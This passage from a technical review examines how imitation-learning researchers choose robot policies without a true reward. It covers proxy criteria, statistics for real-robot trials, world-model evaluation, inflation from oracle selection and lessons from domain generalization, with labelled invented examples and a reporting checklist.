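The returns on the manipulation tasks come from dense rewards, which give credit for progress at every step, and a high return doesn't always mean the agent performed the task well. *Continuous Control with Action Quantization from Demonstrations* (2021), by some of the same researchers, reports that reinforcement learning agents on the door task ended with higher returns than the paper's own method by slapping the handle and yanking the door back. Their success rate was no higher. A criterion that predicts return may be somewhat better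 or worse at predicting success.

All nine tasks supply the complete state as a list of numbers, including the position of any object. The researchers expected state divergence to work with embeddings of camera images too, but they didn't test this. They list images, partial observation and imperfect demonstrations as open problems.

The locomotion demonstrations came from an agent trained on the true reward, and the manipulation demonstrations came from "expert" datasets. An agent that matches the states of a near-optimal demonstrator is almost guaranteed a high return. The result may not carry over to human demonstrations, because Orsini and colleagues found that artificial demonstrations are a poor substitute for them.

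The protocol is better suited to a simulator than to a real robot. Running ten rollouts for each of 25 final policies takes 250 rollouts, or about eight hours on a real robot at two minutes each. Scoring all 20 checkpoints of each run takes 5,000 rollouts, or nearly a week of continuous operation.

### What later studies have repeated

In 2020, before this comparison, Dadashi and colleagues recommended judging an imitator by its distance from the demonstrations when nobody can specify the reward. In 2023, *Imitation Learning from Observation through Optimal Transport* tested a method that trains on a reward built from the Wasserstein distance between the learner's trajectories and the expert's. This reward correlated strongly with the true one in every environment tested. That agrees with the result for state divergence, but it concerns one method that optimizes the distance, not a choice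 among configurations of several methods.

*Imitation Learning by State-Only Distribution Matching* (Boborzi, Straehle and colleagues, 2022) is the closest thing to a second test of selection without a reward. They compared four methods on simulated robots, with learners that see the expert's states but not its actions. They reported one set of results in which they chose each method's policy by a score available during training, and another in which they used the true reward to decide when to stop.

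For OPOLO, an adversarial method, they tried both the lowest policy loss and the highest learned reward over ten consecutive epochs. For f-IRL, which they also class as adversarial, they used the lowest estimated Jensen–Shannon divergence. Their own method fits density models to the expert's state transitions and to the environment's response to actions. It uses these models to estimate the KL divergence between the policy's trajectories and the expert's, and they kept the policy with the lowest estimate.

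When selected this way, the two adversarial methods had widely varying returns. The new method was much more consistent, and it matched or beat the others except in three cases with two or four demonstrations. It was also competitive or better when the true reward was used to decide when to stop training. The variation fits Hussenot and colleagues' finding that an adversarial method's own reward is a poor basis for selection. But the comparison doesn't show that KL divergence is a better criterion in general, because each method was selected by its own score. A fair test would apply one divergence to the policies of all four methods. The comparison also had only three training runs per setting, and the new method and its score came from the same team.

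A learned reward may still be usable after correcting for its drift. *Expert Proximity as Surrogate Rewards for Single Demonstration Imitation Learning* trains a network to predict whether one state can follow another in a single step, and rewards the policy for reaching states from which it could return to the demonstration. On Hopper, Ant and Walker2D, the raw sum of this reward rose and then fell during training, while the true return did not follow that pattern. This is probably because the network became more accurate, and so stricter, as it trained on more data.

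The proposed correction divides the policy's total by the total that the same network gives the demonstration. Suppose that early in training the policy gets 400 and the demonstration gets 800. Later, under a stricter network, a better policy gets 300 and the demonstration gets 320. Selecting by the raw total would pick the early checkpoint, but the ratio rises from 0.50 to 0.94. In the paper's plots, the ratio followed the true return in all five locomotion environments. Some of that agreement is expected because both tend to rise during training, and the plots don't test whether the ratio can choose between configurations. The paper still used the true return to select checkpoints for its main comparison with other methods.

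Other papers have adopted only part of the protocol. *Continuous Control with Action Quantization from Demonstrations* cites the 2021 comparison when it says that success in imitation is ill-defined, and it reports the Wasserstein distance alongside the success rate. It used 25 human demonstrations for each of the four Adroit tasks, so it gives some evidence on the question that machine demonstrations leave open. The new method came closer to the human states than cloning or standard adversarial imitation on all four tasks, and had higher success rates than both on three. On the object-carrying task, however, it didn't reach the human success rate. To provide a reference value for the distances, the researchers repeatedly compared five random human episodes with the other 20, which shows how much human episodes differ from one another.

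However, the team used success rate to tune the paper's own hyperparameters. They sampled 1,000 configurations per task, kept the better half, and chose each setting's value by the average success rate of the configurations that had it.

Other researchers still tuned entirely by the true return, including Arulkumaran and Lillrank in the same year. *A Comparison of Imitation Learning Algorithms for Bimanual Manipulation* (2024) evaluated each configuration ten times during training and gave the tuning program the highest average reward of the ten, so the true reward determined both the configuration and the checkpoint. These examples can't show how common each practice is.

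Since then, research on selection has moved toward real robot arms and large pretrained policies, where rollouts are harder to run. Kim and colleagues cite the 2021 comparison but tested only criteria that need no rollouts, as Huang and colleagues did with Critical Interval MSE. These studies found the same weakness in plain action error on new robots and kinds of policy. No comparable study has tested state divergence, the criterion that did best in 2021, on a sweep of policies that work from camera images.

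## From a sweep to one policy with few judged rollouts

No proxy criterion is reliable enough on its own for choosing the final policy, but several can narrow a sweep to a handful of candidates, which a person can then try on the robot. This approach suits a team at level 3, which has demonstrations, a robot and time to judge a few dozen episodes.

In this invented example, a robot arm has to put a cup on a saucer, and the team has 60 demonstrations. A rollout takes two minutes, including the reset. The sweep covers 25 configurations of a diffusion policy, each trained once.

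### Decisions to make before training

The team sets aside ten complete demonstrations for scoring and trains on the other 50. A team that ranks policies only by state divergence can skip this step, because that criterion works about as well with training demonstrations. The same people should record the training and held-out demonstrations, since a difference in style can raise a good policy's action error.

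Before training starts, the team also writes down the search ranges, the rule for choosing a checkpoint, the ranking criterion and its settings, the definition of success and the number of rollouts. Anyone who decides these after watching the robot may unintentionally favor a policy they already like. *Mulligan* (2026), a study of efficient robot data collection, takes a similar precaution in simulation: it fixes the number of training steps in advance and scores only the final checkpoint.

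The team in the example will keep each run's last checkpoint, after the learning-rate cool-down. It takes its search ranges from papers on other tasks. If the best-ranked configurations lie at the edge of a range, the range was probably too narrow. The team can still extend it, as long as nobody has judged a rollout yet.

### From 25 runs to a shortlist

Action error is the first check because it takes almost no effort to measure and exposes broken runs. In the example, the median error is 3.2 degrees, and the team decided in advance to discard any run above twice the median. Four runs, all with the highest learning rate, exceed 6.4 degrees, so 21 remain. A stricter threshold could discard good policies, because among runs that trained properly, lower action error is weak evidence of a better policy.

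The best ranking criterion depends on what the team can run. State divergence has the best record in simulation, but nobody has tested it on a sweep of camera-based policies, and collecting ten rollouts for each of the 21 policies would take seven hours on the real arm. The team therefore ranks by RACE, with settings fixed in advance, and uses Critical Interval MSE as a second check.

In simulations by Kim and colleagues, the top five checkpoints by RACE included the best of a run's 12 in 95% of runs. The top five by validation loss included it in 75%, and a random five would include it in 42%. The RACE results used settings tuned for each task, so the team should expect a rate below 95%. The team shortlists the top three policies by RACE, plus the best remaining policy by Critical Interval MSE. The next policy by RACE is the first reserve.

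| Candidate (invented) | Rank by RACE | Rank by Critical Interval MSE | Times the arm moved when switched on | Successes from the first 10 starts | Successes from all 20 starts |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1 | 2 | 0 of 3 | – | – |
| B | 2 | 1 | 3 of 3 | 8 | 14 |
| C | 3 | 12 | 3 of 3 | 4 | – |
| D | 9 | 3 | 3 of 3 | 7 | 16 |
| E (reserve) | 4 | 6 | 3 of 3 | 5 | – |

The criteria disagree about C, so the team can look at where its errors occur. Suppose C is accurate until it lowers the cup onto the saucer. RACE penalizes late errors lightly, while Critical Interval MSE counts the placement as heavily as the grasp. The team then has a reason to watch how C's rollouts end, but the disagreement alone doesn't show which criterion is right.

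Candidate A ranks near the top on both criteria but never leaves its rest pose, a failure that held-out demonstrations can't reveal. The team finds this by running each candidate three times, for a few seconds each. A single run may miss the problem. *A Careful Examination of Large Behavior Models for Multitask Dexterous Manipulation* (2025), by a team at the Toyota Research Institute, describes a policy that stayed at its starting pose in 89 of 200 simulated rollouts. Such a policy would pass one check 56% of the time but three in a row only 17%.

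The team replaces A with E. If every candidate had stayed still, the cause would more likely be the data or the lighting, and the team would do better to trim the idle start of each demonstration and repeat the sweep.

### Judging the candidates from matched starts

The team draws ten positions for the cup and saucer at random. It runs all four candidates in random order from each position before moving to the next, and the judge doesn't know which policy is running. *The Gaussian Is Enough* (2026) uses the same arrangement, so that changes in lighting, wear and the operator's attention affect all policies about equally.

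Such changes can be large. *Robot Learning as an Empirical Science* (Kress-Gazit, Hashimoto and colleagues, 2024) describes a shirt-folding policy that succeeded in 13 of 20 rollouts. After someone reorganized the lab, the policy failed in all eight rollouts from the same starting positions. If the team had tested one policy before the reorganization and another after it, the second would have looked far worse because of the reorganization.

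Starting positions also affect the comparison. Kress-Gazit and colleagues compared this policy with another from five positions. Both always succeeded from three and mostly failed from a fourth, so giving each policy different positions could have made similar policies seem very different. According to *Benchmarking Real-World Robotic Manipulation through Stochastic Challenges* (2026), shared arrangements make the comparison more efficient, but independently drawn ones give better evidence about arrangements nobody has tried.

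After ten starts, the team keeps only the candidates within two successes of the leader, which leaves B and D. Over 20 starts, D succeeds 16 times and B 14 times. Both succeed from 12 starts and both fail from two. Of the other six, D alone succeeds from four and B alone from two. The exact McNemar test, which *Mulligan* also uses, uses only these six. If each policy were equally likely to be the one that succeeds, a split at least this uneven would occur 69% of the time. This doesn't prove that D is better, but the team has to choose one, and it chooses D because its rule was to keep the policy with more successes.

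### How much a success count can settle

If a policy's true success rate is p, the rate measured over n independent rollouts has a standard error of

$$\sqrt{\frac{p(1-p)}{n}}$$

For ten rollouts at p = 0.7, this is 14.5 percentage points. Halving it takes four times as many rollouts. To show that two policies differ, the number of rollouts needed for each is approximately

$$n \approx \frac{(1.96+0.84)^2\,\big[p_1(1-p_1)+p_2(1-p_2)\big]}{(p_1-p_2)^2}$$

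The 1.96 corresponds to a 5% chance of declaring a difference between equal policies, and the 0.84 corresponds to an 80% chance of detecting a real difference. Distinguishing a 60% success rate from a 70% one takes about 350 rollouts per policy, or more than 23 hours for both policies at two minutes per rollout. Distinguishing 50% from 80% takes about 36 rollouts per policy.

Most published comparisons are much smaller. *PhAIL* (2026) surveyed 13 papers that tested vision-language-action policies on real robots. These papers typically used 10 to 20 trials per condition, and none reported confidence intervals or paired tests.

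Choosing a policy takes less evidence than proving that it is better. Suppose two policies have true success rates of 60% and 70%, and the team runs each one ten times and keeps the one with more successes, tossing a coin for ties. The team will pick the worse policy about a third of the time. Each wrong pick lowers the success rate by ten percentage points, so the average loss is about three points. If the true rates are 50% and 80%, the team will pick the worse policy about 7% of the time, for an average loss of about two points. Ten rollouts per policy are therefore often enough to choose from a good shortlist, but far too few to support a published ranking.

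### Stopping early

Running ten trials, testing for a difference, and adding ten more if the result is unclear makes a false positive more likely with an ordinary test, because each extra look is another chance for one. Sequential tests allow repeated looks because they require stronger evidence at each look than an ordinary test does.

*Is Your Imitation Learning Policy Better than Mine?* (Snyder, Hancock and colleagues, 2025) presents STEP, a sequential test that requires the evaluator to fix a maximum number of rollouts in advance. For two checkpoints of a towel-folding policy that succeeded in 56% and 92% of 50 rollouts each, STEP would have stopped after 19 to 23 rollouts per checkpoint, depending on the maximum. STEP did not detect a difference between two pretrained policies that succeeded in 68% and 76% of 100 rollouts. Snyder and colleagues estimate that if those were the true rates,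 the evaluator would have to allow for 500 rollouts.

A later test, N-SCORE, also accepts partial credit. Snyder, Badithela and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Binary Success*, define a running score X that starts at 1. After each pair of trials, the program multiplies it by

$$1 + \xi\,(r_{\text{new}} - r_{\text{old}})$$

where the r's are the two policies' results, between 0 and 1, and ξ is a stake between 0 and 1 that the program sets from earlier trials. If the new policy is no better, X doesn't grow on average, so the chance that it ever reaches 20 is at most 5%. The evaluator can stop as soon as it does.

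With a fixed stake of 0.5, each start from which only D succeeds multiplies X by 1.5, and each from which only B succeeds halves it. After the 20 starts in the example, X is 1.5⁴ × 0.5² ≈ 1.3, far below 20. Reaching 20 from 1 would take eight D-only successes in a row, ignoring ties. On existing robot data, N-SCORE with graded results needed up to 50% fewer trials than the best sequential tests for success-or-failure results.

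Comparing several policies requires further correction because each pair adds a chance of error, and four candidates make six pairs. The simplest correction divides the allowed 5% error equally among the pairs. *AnyRank* (Badithela, Snyder and colleagues, 2026) instead passes a pair's share on to the remaining pairs once the test has decided that pair, and directs more trials to policies that are hard to separate. It needed up to half as many robot trials as equal division.

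### Partial credit and Elo scores

A success rate ignores how far a policy got in the rollouts it failed. Kress-Gazit and colleagues tested a pancake policy that completed the task in 4 of 23 rollouts but flipped the pancake in all 23. A checklist of stages records this partial progress, but turning it into a numerical score requires deciding, for example, whether a dropped cup counts as 0.3 or 0.6 of a success.

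Elo ratings, which come from chess, need only an order of outcomes. Huang and colleagues used them for their real-arm experiments. For each stage of pouring water, for example, they defined four levels, from not approaching the bottle to grasping it without slipping. Every policy starts with a rating R of 1,500. A program repeatedly draws two policies and one recorded rollout from each, and the rollout with the higher level wins. The expected result for policy A is

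$$E_A = \frac{1}{1+10^{(R_B-R_A)/400}}$$

and A's rating changes by 32(S − E_A), where S is 1 for a win, 0.5 for a tie and 0 for a loss. A lead of 100 points corresponds to an expected result of 0.64. After 200,000 draws, each policy's score is its average rating over the second half. In two of their settings, resampling the rollouts changed the order of the Elo scores less than the order of partial-success scores.

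The 200,000 draws reuse the same rollouts, so they add no information. The ratings can also rank the wrong policy higher. Suppose one policy always gets the cup just short of the saucer, while another succeeds 40% of the time and otherwise fails at once. The first wins 60% of the draws and rates about 70 points higher, although it never completes the task. The team in the example therefore chooses by success rate and uses the stages only to understand failures.

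Ratings also produce a complete order even when the data don't justify one. Badithela and colleagues examined rankings on RoboArena, a benchmark in which people compare policies on real robots. The rankings came from Bradley–Terry models, which use the same formula as Elo. Some policies switched order as more trials were added, and one ranking placed a policy above another that was better according to AnyRank. Most of these rankings used people's preferences while AnyRank used progress scores, which may explain part of the disagreement.

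### People as judges

A person's verdict is a legitimate signal when anyone can see the task's outcome and the team reports how many rollouts it judged. In the example, the team judged 60 rollouts in two hours to make its choice.

Even visible outcomes can be ambiguous. *Robot Learning as an Empirical Science* reports that three of its authors watched a robot pour ice into a sink, hesitate, and then tip the empty cup over on the table. Two called it a failure and one a success. The paper recommends that the person who designed the behavior write detailed success criteria and someone else apply them, which exposes gaps in the wording. It also advises against having demonstrators run the trials, because people who know the robot well tend to set up the scene in its favor.

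Occasional judging mistakes matter less than leniency toward one policy. Cowling corrected 27 of 1,340 outcome labels (2%) after checking the camera recordings. But if a judge who knows which policy is new excuses one in ten of its failures, a true success rate of 60% is recorded as 64%. Blind trials prevent this, and video lets a second person check doubtful cases.

### Reporting on fresh rollouts

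The team chose D partly because it succeeded in 16 of 20 rollouts, so that result probably overstates how well it performs. *SuperSuit* (2026), which reports the best of three checkpoints for each condition, acknowledges that this biases its success rates upward. To avoid the problem, the team runs D from 30 new positions and reports only those results. D succeeds 21 times, or 70%.

The Wilson interval gives a range of plausible true rates for a measured rate p̂ over n rollouts. With z = 1.96 for 95% confidence, it is

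$$\frac{\hat p + \frac{z^2}{2n} \pm z\sqrt{\frac{\hat p(1-\hat p)}{n}+\frac{z^2}{4n^2}}}{1+\frac{z^2}{n}}$$

For D, the interval runs from 52% to 83%. It applies only to this trained policy, and retraining the same configuration with another seed could give a different result. If the new rollouts had gone much worse than the earlier ones, the team should have suspected a change in the lab and rerun some of the original positions before blaming the policy. The final test brings the total to 90 rollouts, or three hours.

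### Simulators and learned world models

A simulator of the task can replace many robot trials. Kripner and Straka ran 1,000 trials for each simulated model but only 25 for each model on the real arm, so they interpreted only large differences on the arm. For example, a policy pretrained in simulation succeeded 18 times, while one without that pretraining succeeded twice.

Simulators can also be wrong. The Toyota team found two tasks on which every policy did better on the real robot than in simulation. In one of them, turning a mug the right way up, the simulator's time limit was probably too short, since applying the same limit to the real rollouts lowered their success rate to a similar level. An error that affects all policies equally doesn't change their ranking, but a short time limit could put a slow, reliable policy below a faster, less reliable one.

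A learned world model is a network that predicts future camera images from the current ones and the robot's actions. The policy chooses its actions from the generated images, and a person or another model judges whether the video shows the robot succeeding. *ProWorld* (2026) reports a correlation of 0.95 between generated and real success rates over 12 combinations of policy and task, while two other world models reached 0.33 and 0.67. *PlayWorld* (2026) reports a correlation of 0.88. *Beyond Successful Robot Demonstrations* (2026) reports 0.98 for six policies, but its world model received each policy's whole action sequence at once, so the policies never had to react to generated images.

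These correlations probably overstate how well a world model would rank a shortlist. The policies differed widely in success, and *ProWorld*'s comparison mixes tasks, so a model that could only predict which tasks are hard would still show some correlation. Badithela and colleagues found a correlation of 0.05 for six general-purpose policies, and 0.89 for policies that fold a towel, after fine-tuning the world model on recordings of a robot's play. Using the better model to plan the robot trials reduced them only from 204 to 195.

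World models also tend to overestimate success, because they generate successes that would not happen. This makes poor policies look closer to good ones. The line fitted to *ProWorld*'s results predicts 18% success for a policy that never succeeds in reality, or 11% after the world model is trained on examples of failure. *DreamTrue* (2026) found that earlier world models often showed failed grasps succeeding, especially for weak policies. Its training method reduced the average error in success rates from 12.9 to 7.1 percentage points, measured against a simulator rather than a robot.

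In *Video World Models Need Predictable Latents* (2026), some world models reversed the real ranking of two policies when generating video with only two sampling steps. *WorldFailBench* (2026) found that which of six world models was most accurate depended on the task.

Teams should therefore test a world model on their own task, using policies whose real results they already know. In the example, the model should rank B and D above C and E. Candidate A can also be used as a test. If the generated video shows A's arm reaching for the cup, the world model isn't following the policy's actions.

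## What tuning on the true reward does to comparisons between methods

When researchers choose a policy by its true return and then report that return, luck can make the reported score higher than the policy's average return. More rollouts reduce this error. But even an accurate score can mislead, because someone without the true reward may be unable to identify that policy in the sweep.

### The best of several noisy scores

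Suppose ten policies each have a 50% chance of succeeding in any rollout, and a researcher tests each one ten times. The highest of the ten success rates will be about 74% on average, but the policy that achieved it will still average 50% on new rollouts.

If F(k) is the chance that one policy has at most k successes in n rollouts, the chance that all N policies have at most k is F(k) to the power N. The average number of successes for the highest scorer is therefore

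$$\mathbb{E}[\text{best}] = \sum_{k=0}^{n-1}\big(1 - F(k)^N\big)$$

| Number of equal policies | Average best score, 10 rollouts each | Average best score, 50 rollouts each |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50% | 50% |
| 10 | 74% | 61% |
| 100 | 87% | 68% |

The average inflation is at most √(ln N / 2n). Quadrupling the number of rollouts halves this limit, which grows only slowly with the number of candidates. The inflation is also smaller when one policy is clearly the best, because that policy is usually selected even without lucky rollouts.

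Inflation distorts a comparison when one method gets more tries than another. If a new method has 100 configurations and the baseline has ten, the new method will look 13 points better when each policy is scored on ten rollouts, even if all 110 policies are equally good. Extra random seeds have the same effect. *Probe with Participation Trophies* (2026), which trains language models on random rewards, plots the highest score over the available seeds but warns that this maximum depends on the number of seeds and "estimates neither mean performance nor a capability ...". Retesting the chosen policy on fresh rollouts removes the inflation and takes little effort in simulation.

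### A choice the user cannot repeat

Fresh rollouts don't help someone who can't identify the good policy in the first place. Consider two invented methods with five configurations each, where enough rollouts have made the success rates practically exact:

| Method | Best configuration | Second | Third | Fourth | Fifth | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sensitive | 92% | 70% | 45% | 30% | 13% | 50% |
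| Robust | 80% | 78% | 76% | 74% | 72% | 76% |

The sensitive method wins by 12 points under oracle selection. If a proxy criterion ranks the second-best configuration first for both methods, the robust method wins by 8 points.

Suppose the criterion selects the best of the five configurations with probability q and otherwise picks one of the other four at random. The sensitive method then has an average success rate of 92q + 39.5(1 − q) percent, and the robust method 80q + 75(1 − q) percent. These are equal at q ≈ 0.75, so the sensitive method is the better choice only if the criterion finds the best configuration more than about three times out of four.

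A person who can judge a few policies on the robot is somewhere between these cases. For offline reinforcement learning, Kurenkov and Kolesnikov recommend plotting the expected best result against the number of policies someone can test. If a sweep produced N policies with scores v₁ ≤ … ≤ v_N, the expected best of b policies drawn at random, with repeats allowed, is

$$\sum_{i=1}^{N} v_i\left[\left(\frac{i}{N}\right)^b - \left(\frac{i-1}{N}\right)^b\right]$$

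For the invented methods, this gives:

| Policies judged | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sensitive | 50% | 66% | 74% | 79.3% | 83% |
| Robust | 76% | 78% | 78% | 78.9% | 79% |

The sensitive method overtakes the robust one only at the fourth policy. A paper that reports just the best configuration hides this crossing.

Kurenkov and Kolesnikov found such crossings in published results. On one dataset for the simulated robot Hopper, behavioral cloning had an expected return of 1,794 if the user could test one policy, against 1,773 for CQL, a leading offline method. With three policies, cloning was still ahead, at 2,179 against 2,072. With 30 policies, CQL reached 2,832. Cloning had only three configurations, so its score could not rise further, and trying more of them might have narrowed the gap.

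The best evidence for this effect in imitation learning comes from Hussenot and colleagues' manipulation tasks, where choosing hyperparameters by the true return gave much better policies than choosing them by any proxy. They conclude that the usual practice of tuning on the true return can significantly overestimate how well an algorithm will perform when no reward is available.

On the pen task, for example, some cloned policies beat the demonstrator. Small deviations from the demonstrator's actions help some policies and hurt others, and selecting by return keeps the ones they helped.

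Part of the gap may come from selection, because the study appears to score each chosen policy on the same 50 episodes used to choose it. If returns vary between episodes with a standard deviation of 0.3, on a scale where the demonstrator averages 1, the best of 500 equally good policies would score about 0.13 too high. Whatever its cause, the gap appears for all three algorithms, so it is evidence of overestimation rather than of a reversed ranking. Hussenot and colleagues recommend that papers compare how sensitive algorithms are to their hyperparameters, as well as how they perform with the best ones.

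### How much information the choice conveys

Choosing one of N candidates by true reward conveys at most log₂ N bits of information. A sweep of 100 configurations with 20 checkpoints each has 2,000 candidates, so the choice conveys at most about 11 bits. A reinforcement learning run of a million steps would receive a million reward values. Someone might therefore object that selection uses too little of the true reward to matter.

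But those 11 bits can decide the result. Each bit can double the chance of getting a good policy compared with a random pick, so if a share p of the candidates is good, log₂(1/p) bits can raise that chance from p to 1. In the Humanoid sweep by Dadashi and colleagues, seven of 729 configurations had a return above 1,000. A random pick would find one about 1% of the time, and finding one every time takes only log₂(729/7) ≈ 6.7 bits.

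The number of bits also grows with the number of separate choices. Choosing a configuration and checkpoint separately for each of nine tasks can convey 99 bits, while choosing one configuration and one stopping time for all nine conveys 11. Neither figure includes what the researchers learned from the true reward when they set the search ranges.

### When the method claims to have learned the reward

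Oracle selection causes a further problem for methods meant to infer what the demonstrator wanted. Each run in a sweep produces a different hypothesis about the demonstrator's goal. A researcher who keeps the run whose policy earns the most true reward is using that reward to pick the right hypothesis. That policy's success shows that the sweep contained a good hypothesis, but not that the method can infer one from demonstrations.

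Tanaka, Kutsuzawa and colleagues (2026), in *SynIL*, report a case of this unusually openly. Their method rates the quality of unlabeled demonstrations by synergy, the degree to which a few coordinated patterns account for the movement of all the joints. A demonstration with no movement would score well, so they add a term for how much the states and actions vary:

$$\xi = \log \zeta + \eta \log \bar\sigma$$

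Here ζ is the synergy, σ̄ is the variation and η is a weight. The method then trains a reward function to reproduce these scores. The paper sets η by hand to 0.05, the value that gave the highest correlation with the true reward. With this value, the correlations are above 0.8 on seven of nine locomotion datasets, and the paper presents them as evidence that synergy measures quality.

In their limitations section, Tanaka and colleagues acknowledge that this tuning used the true reward, but they argue that the results still show that synergy contains enough information to judge demonstrations, given suitable settings. They also argue that using the same settings for three different robots suggests little sensitivity to the task. The first argument supports the claim that the method could judge demonstrations if given the right settings, but not that it does so without any reward information.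 The second is partly convincing, because choosing η from ten values would convey only about three bits of information, too little to fit nine datasets in detail. But η also determines how strongly the reward favors movement over staying still, and moving is a large part of succeeding at a locomotion task.

The same η also worked on two manipulation tasks with human demonstrations, where the success rate rose from 57% with cloning to 94% on one task and from 24% to 49% on the other. This is better evidence, because those datasets had no dense reward to tune η against. But Tanaka and colleagues tuned the policy-learning settings by hand for the highest performance, so these results also depend on the true reward.

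In simulation, a researcher can repeat the selection with a proxy criterion and check the result against the true reward. That check is impossible when nobody knows the demonstrator's values. Suppose a care robot learns from recordings how one person likes to be helped out of a chair. One learned reward favors speed, another favors steadiness, and both fit the recordings equally well. A benchmark result that relied on the true reward to choose between such candidates doesn't show whether the method would choose correctly here. The person could try both versions and say which is better, but those judgments would then be part of the method, and a paper should count them.

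### What can be said for oracle selection

Oracle selection does measure a method's potential, and the difference between the oracle and proxy results shows anyone developing selection criteria how much a better criterion could gain. Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz (2020), in *In Search of Lost Domain Generalization*, accept oracle selection for methods that don't yet have a selection rule, although they call such methods "incomplete". They ask researchers to label oracle results, limit access to the test data, and never compare an oracle-tuned method with a baseline tuned without the oracle.

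They limited their own oracle to 20 configurations per algorithm, or about 4.3 bits per choice, and to the final checkpoint of each run. They note that such a limit can make the result pessimistic as well as optimistic, since a longer search might find something better. The measured potential therefore depends on both the method and the search.

Arulkumaran and Lillrank gave all their algorithms the same number of evaluations to keep the comparison fair. Equal tuning budgets prevent one method from winning through extra tries, but the two invented methods had five configurations each, and their ranking still reversed.

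*A Clean Slate for Offline Reinforcement Learning* (Jackson, Berdica and colleagues, 2025) proposes a stricter version of this defense. It defines a method as an algorithm plus a fixed range for each hyperparameter, because changing the ranges for each task means testing a different method each time. The evaluation simulates a user who can run a limited number of test episodes. Eight trained policies are drawn at random, and a bandit algorithm uses the returns observed so far to choose which policy to run for the next episode, balancing promising policies against little-tested ones. The reported score is the true average return of the policy that looks best so far.

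On one Hopper dataset, counting single episodes instead of averaging over them showed that testing more policies temporarily made the choice worse. Some policies had a mediocre average return but occasionally did better than the consistently good ones. As the bandit tried each policy for the first time, it became more likely to prefer one of these "distractor policies". The comparison also showed that three methods that learn a model of the environment had depended on familiar benchmarks. They had originally been tested only on simulated locomotion, and on the other datasets they never ranked above sixth out of ten and failed to beat cloning.

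A benchmark needs some measure of performance, and the true return is the obvious one. This last defense of tuning on the true return justifies using it to score the final policy, but not to choose that policy. Hussenot and colleagues separated the two steps. The ranking of methods may then depend on which proxy criterion is used to choose the policy, since action error, for example, favors cloning. A paper can address this by reporting results under two or three criteria, or by letting each method specify its own selection rule, as Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz recommend. The second option compares complete procedures, which is what a user needs.

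### The precedent of domain generalization

Image classification research has had a similar dispute. In domain generalization, a program trains on labeled images from several domains, such as photographs, paintings and cartoons, and must then classify images from a new domain, such as sketches. Researchers are not supposed to tune on the sketches. Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz observed that some papers did not report how hyperparameters were chosen, so readers could not rule out tuning on the test data.

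To compare methods consistently, they built a testbed called DomainBed, with nine algorithms, seven datasets and three selection rules. They tried 20 random hyperparameter configurations of each algorithm for each test domain. They repeated the study three times with new random choices, training 45,900 networks in all. The baseline, empirical risk minimization, trains on the pooled images from all the training domains.

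When hyperparameters were chosen using held-out images from the training domains, plain training averaged 67.0% accuracy and the best alternative averaged 67.2%. No alternative beat plain training by more than one point under any of the three selection rules. The published version by Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz covers 14 algorithms and reaches the same conclusion.

The reported advantages shrank partly because of consistent selection and partly because Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz used a larger network and more varied training images than many earlier papers did. With these changes, plain training beat the best previously published result on four datasets. On one of them, PACS, it scored 85.7%, compared with 84.5%. Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz don't claim to have refuted the earlier methods, some of which might improve with the same changes.

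On one of their datasets, Colored MNIST, the comparison between two methods depended on how configurations were selected. The task is to sort handwritten digits into two groups, with color as a misleading cue. Under oracle selection, a method called invariant risk minimization scored 70.2% and plain training scored 58.5%. Selection on held-out images from the training domains gave 51.8% and 52.0%, barely better than guessing. Invariant risk minimization can evidently learn a rule that works in the new domain. But color is still a useful cue in the held-out images, so accuracy on them doesn't show which configuration has learned to ignore it.

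Later work found that DomainBed still allowed some leakage from the test domains. Yu, Zhang and colleagues (2023), in *Rethinking the Evaluation Protocol of Domain Generalization*, point out that researchers can use test results to set the search ranges, just as Orsini and colleagues used true returns to prune theirs. The networks were also pretrained on labeled photographs that resemble some of the test domains.

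Yu and colleagues measured how much accuracy the oracle added in four experiments. The gain was between 0.07 and 1.26 points with one test domain, and between 0.04 and 0.72 points when one configuration had to serve three test domains. Imitation researchers could try to reduce the gain in the same way, by choosing one configuration for all their tasks.

When Yu and colleagues changed the pretraining and used more test domains where the data allowed it, one recent method fell from third place to eighth out of ten, and another rose from seventh to second. They made both changes together, so we can't tell from the new ranking how much selection alone mattered. SWAD stayed first on every leaderboard, two to three points ahead of plain training, so some reported advantages remain under stricter evaluation.

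Plain training has remained hard to beat. *Domain Generalization Under Posterior Drift* (2025) cites a better-tuned version of plain training that outperformed recent methods on DomainBed, although it proves that pooling the data is suboptimal when the correct label for the same input differs between domains. *Domain Generalization for Smartphone-Based Human Activity Recognition* (Napoli and Borin, 2026) reports more than 410,000 experiments on recognizing activities from phone sensors, in which alternative training objectives rarely beat plain training consistently. Choosing checkpoints by data from the training domains recovered only 53% of the oracle's gain when the dataset changed, and 26% when the phone's position on the body changed.

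Selection is therefore still a major weakness in domain generalization six years after DomainBed. Imitation learning may be in a harder position, because its researchers have to replace the true return with a different quantity, while researchers in domain generalization can at least measure accuracy, the quantity they care about, on held-out data from other domains.

### A checklist for reading a paper

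1. What chose the configuration? If the paper doesn't say and the benchmark has a reward function, assume oracle selection.
2. What chose the checkpoint? A "best" score or a peak on a learning curve usually means that the true return did.
3. Where did the search ranges and defaults come from? If they come from earlier work on the same tasks, the true reward may have shaped them.
4. Did every method, including the baselines, get the same number of configurations and seeds? If not, the method with more tries has an advantage.
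5. Did the final score come from new rollouts? If not, compare the claimed advantage with the inflation expected for that number of candidates and rollouts.
6. How does a typical configuration perform? If the paper reports only the best one, a sensitive method and a robust one can look alike.
7. Does the paper claim to have learned the reward or the demonstrator's intentions? If so, check that the true reward entered only after the authors had fixed their choice.

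A result tuned on the true reward still has value. It usually shows how well a method can perform with well-chosen hyperparameters, so someone without the reward should expect worse performance. A large advantage over a baseline tuned in the same way may well remain for such a user, but a lead of a few points is weak evidence that the method will do better for them.

### A minimal reporting standard

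The sweep's logs already contain most of what a reader needs, so reporting it requires no further training. The example in the table is invented.

| What to report, for every method | Example |
|---|---|
| Search | 25 random configurations, three seeds each, with ranges taken from other tasks |
| Checkpoint rule | Last checkpoint, fixed in advance |
| Selection rule and the information it uses | Lowest state divergence over ten unscored rollouts (level 2) |
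| Judged rollouts used for selection | None |
| Success under that rule | 61%, from 100 new rollouts |
| Success of a randomly chosen configuration | 48% |
| Success under oracle selection, labeled as such | 83%, from 100 new rollouts |

Here, the selection rule gained 13 of the 35 points that separate the random configuration from the oracle. Publishing the score of every policy in the sweep would also let readers calculate the score to expect if they can judge three or ten policies.

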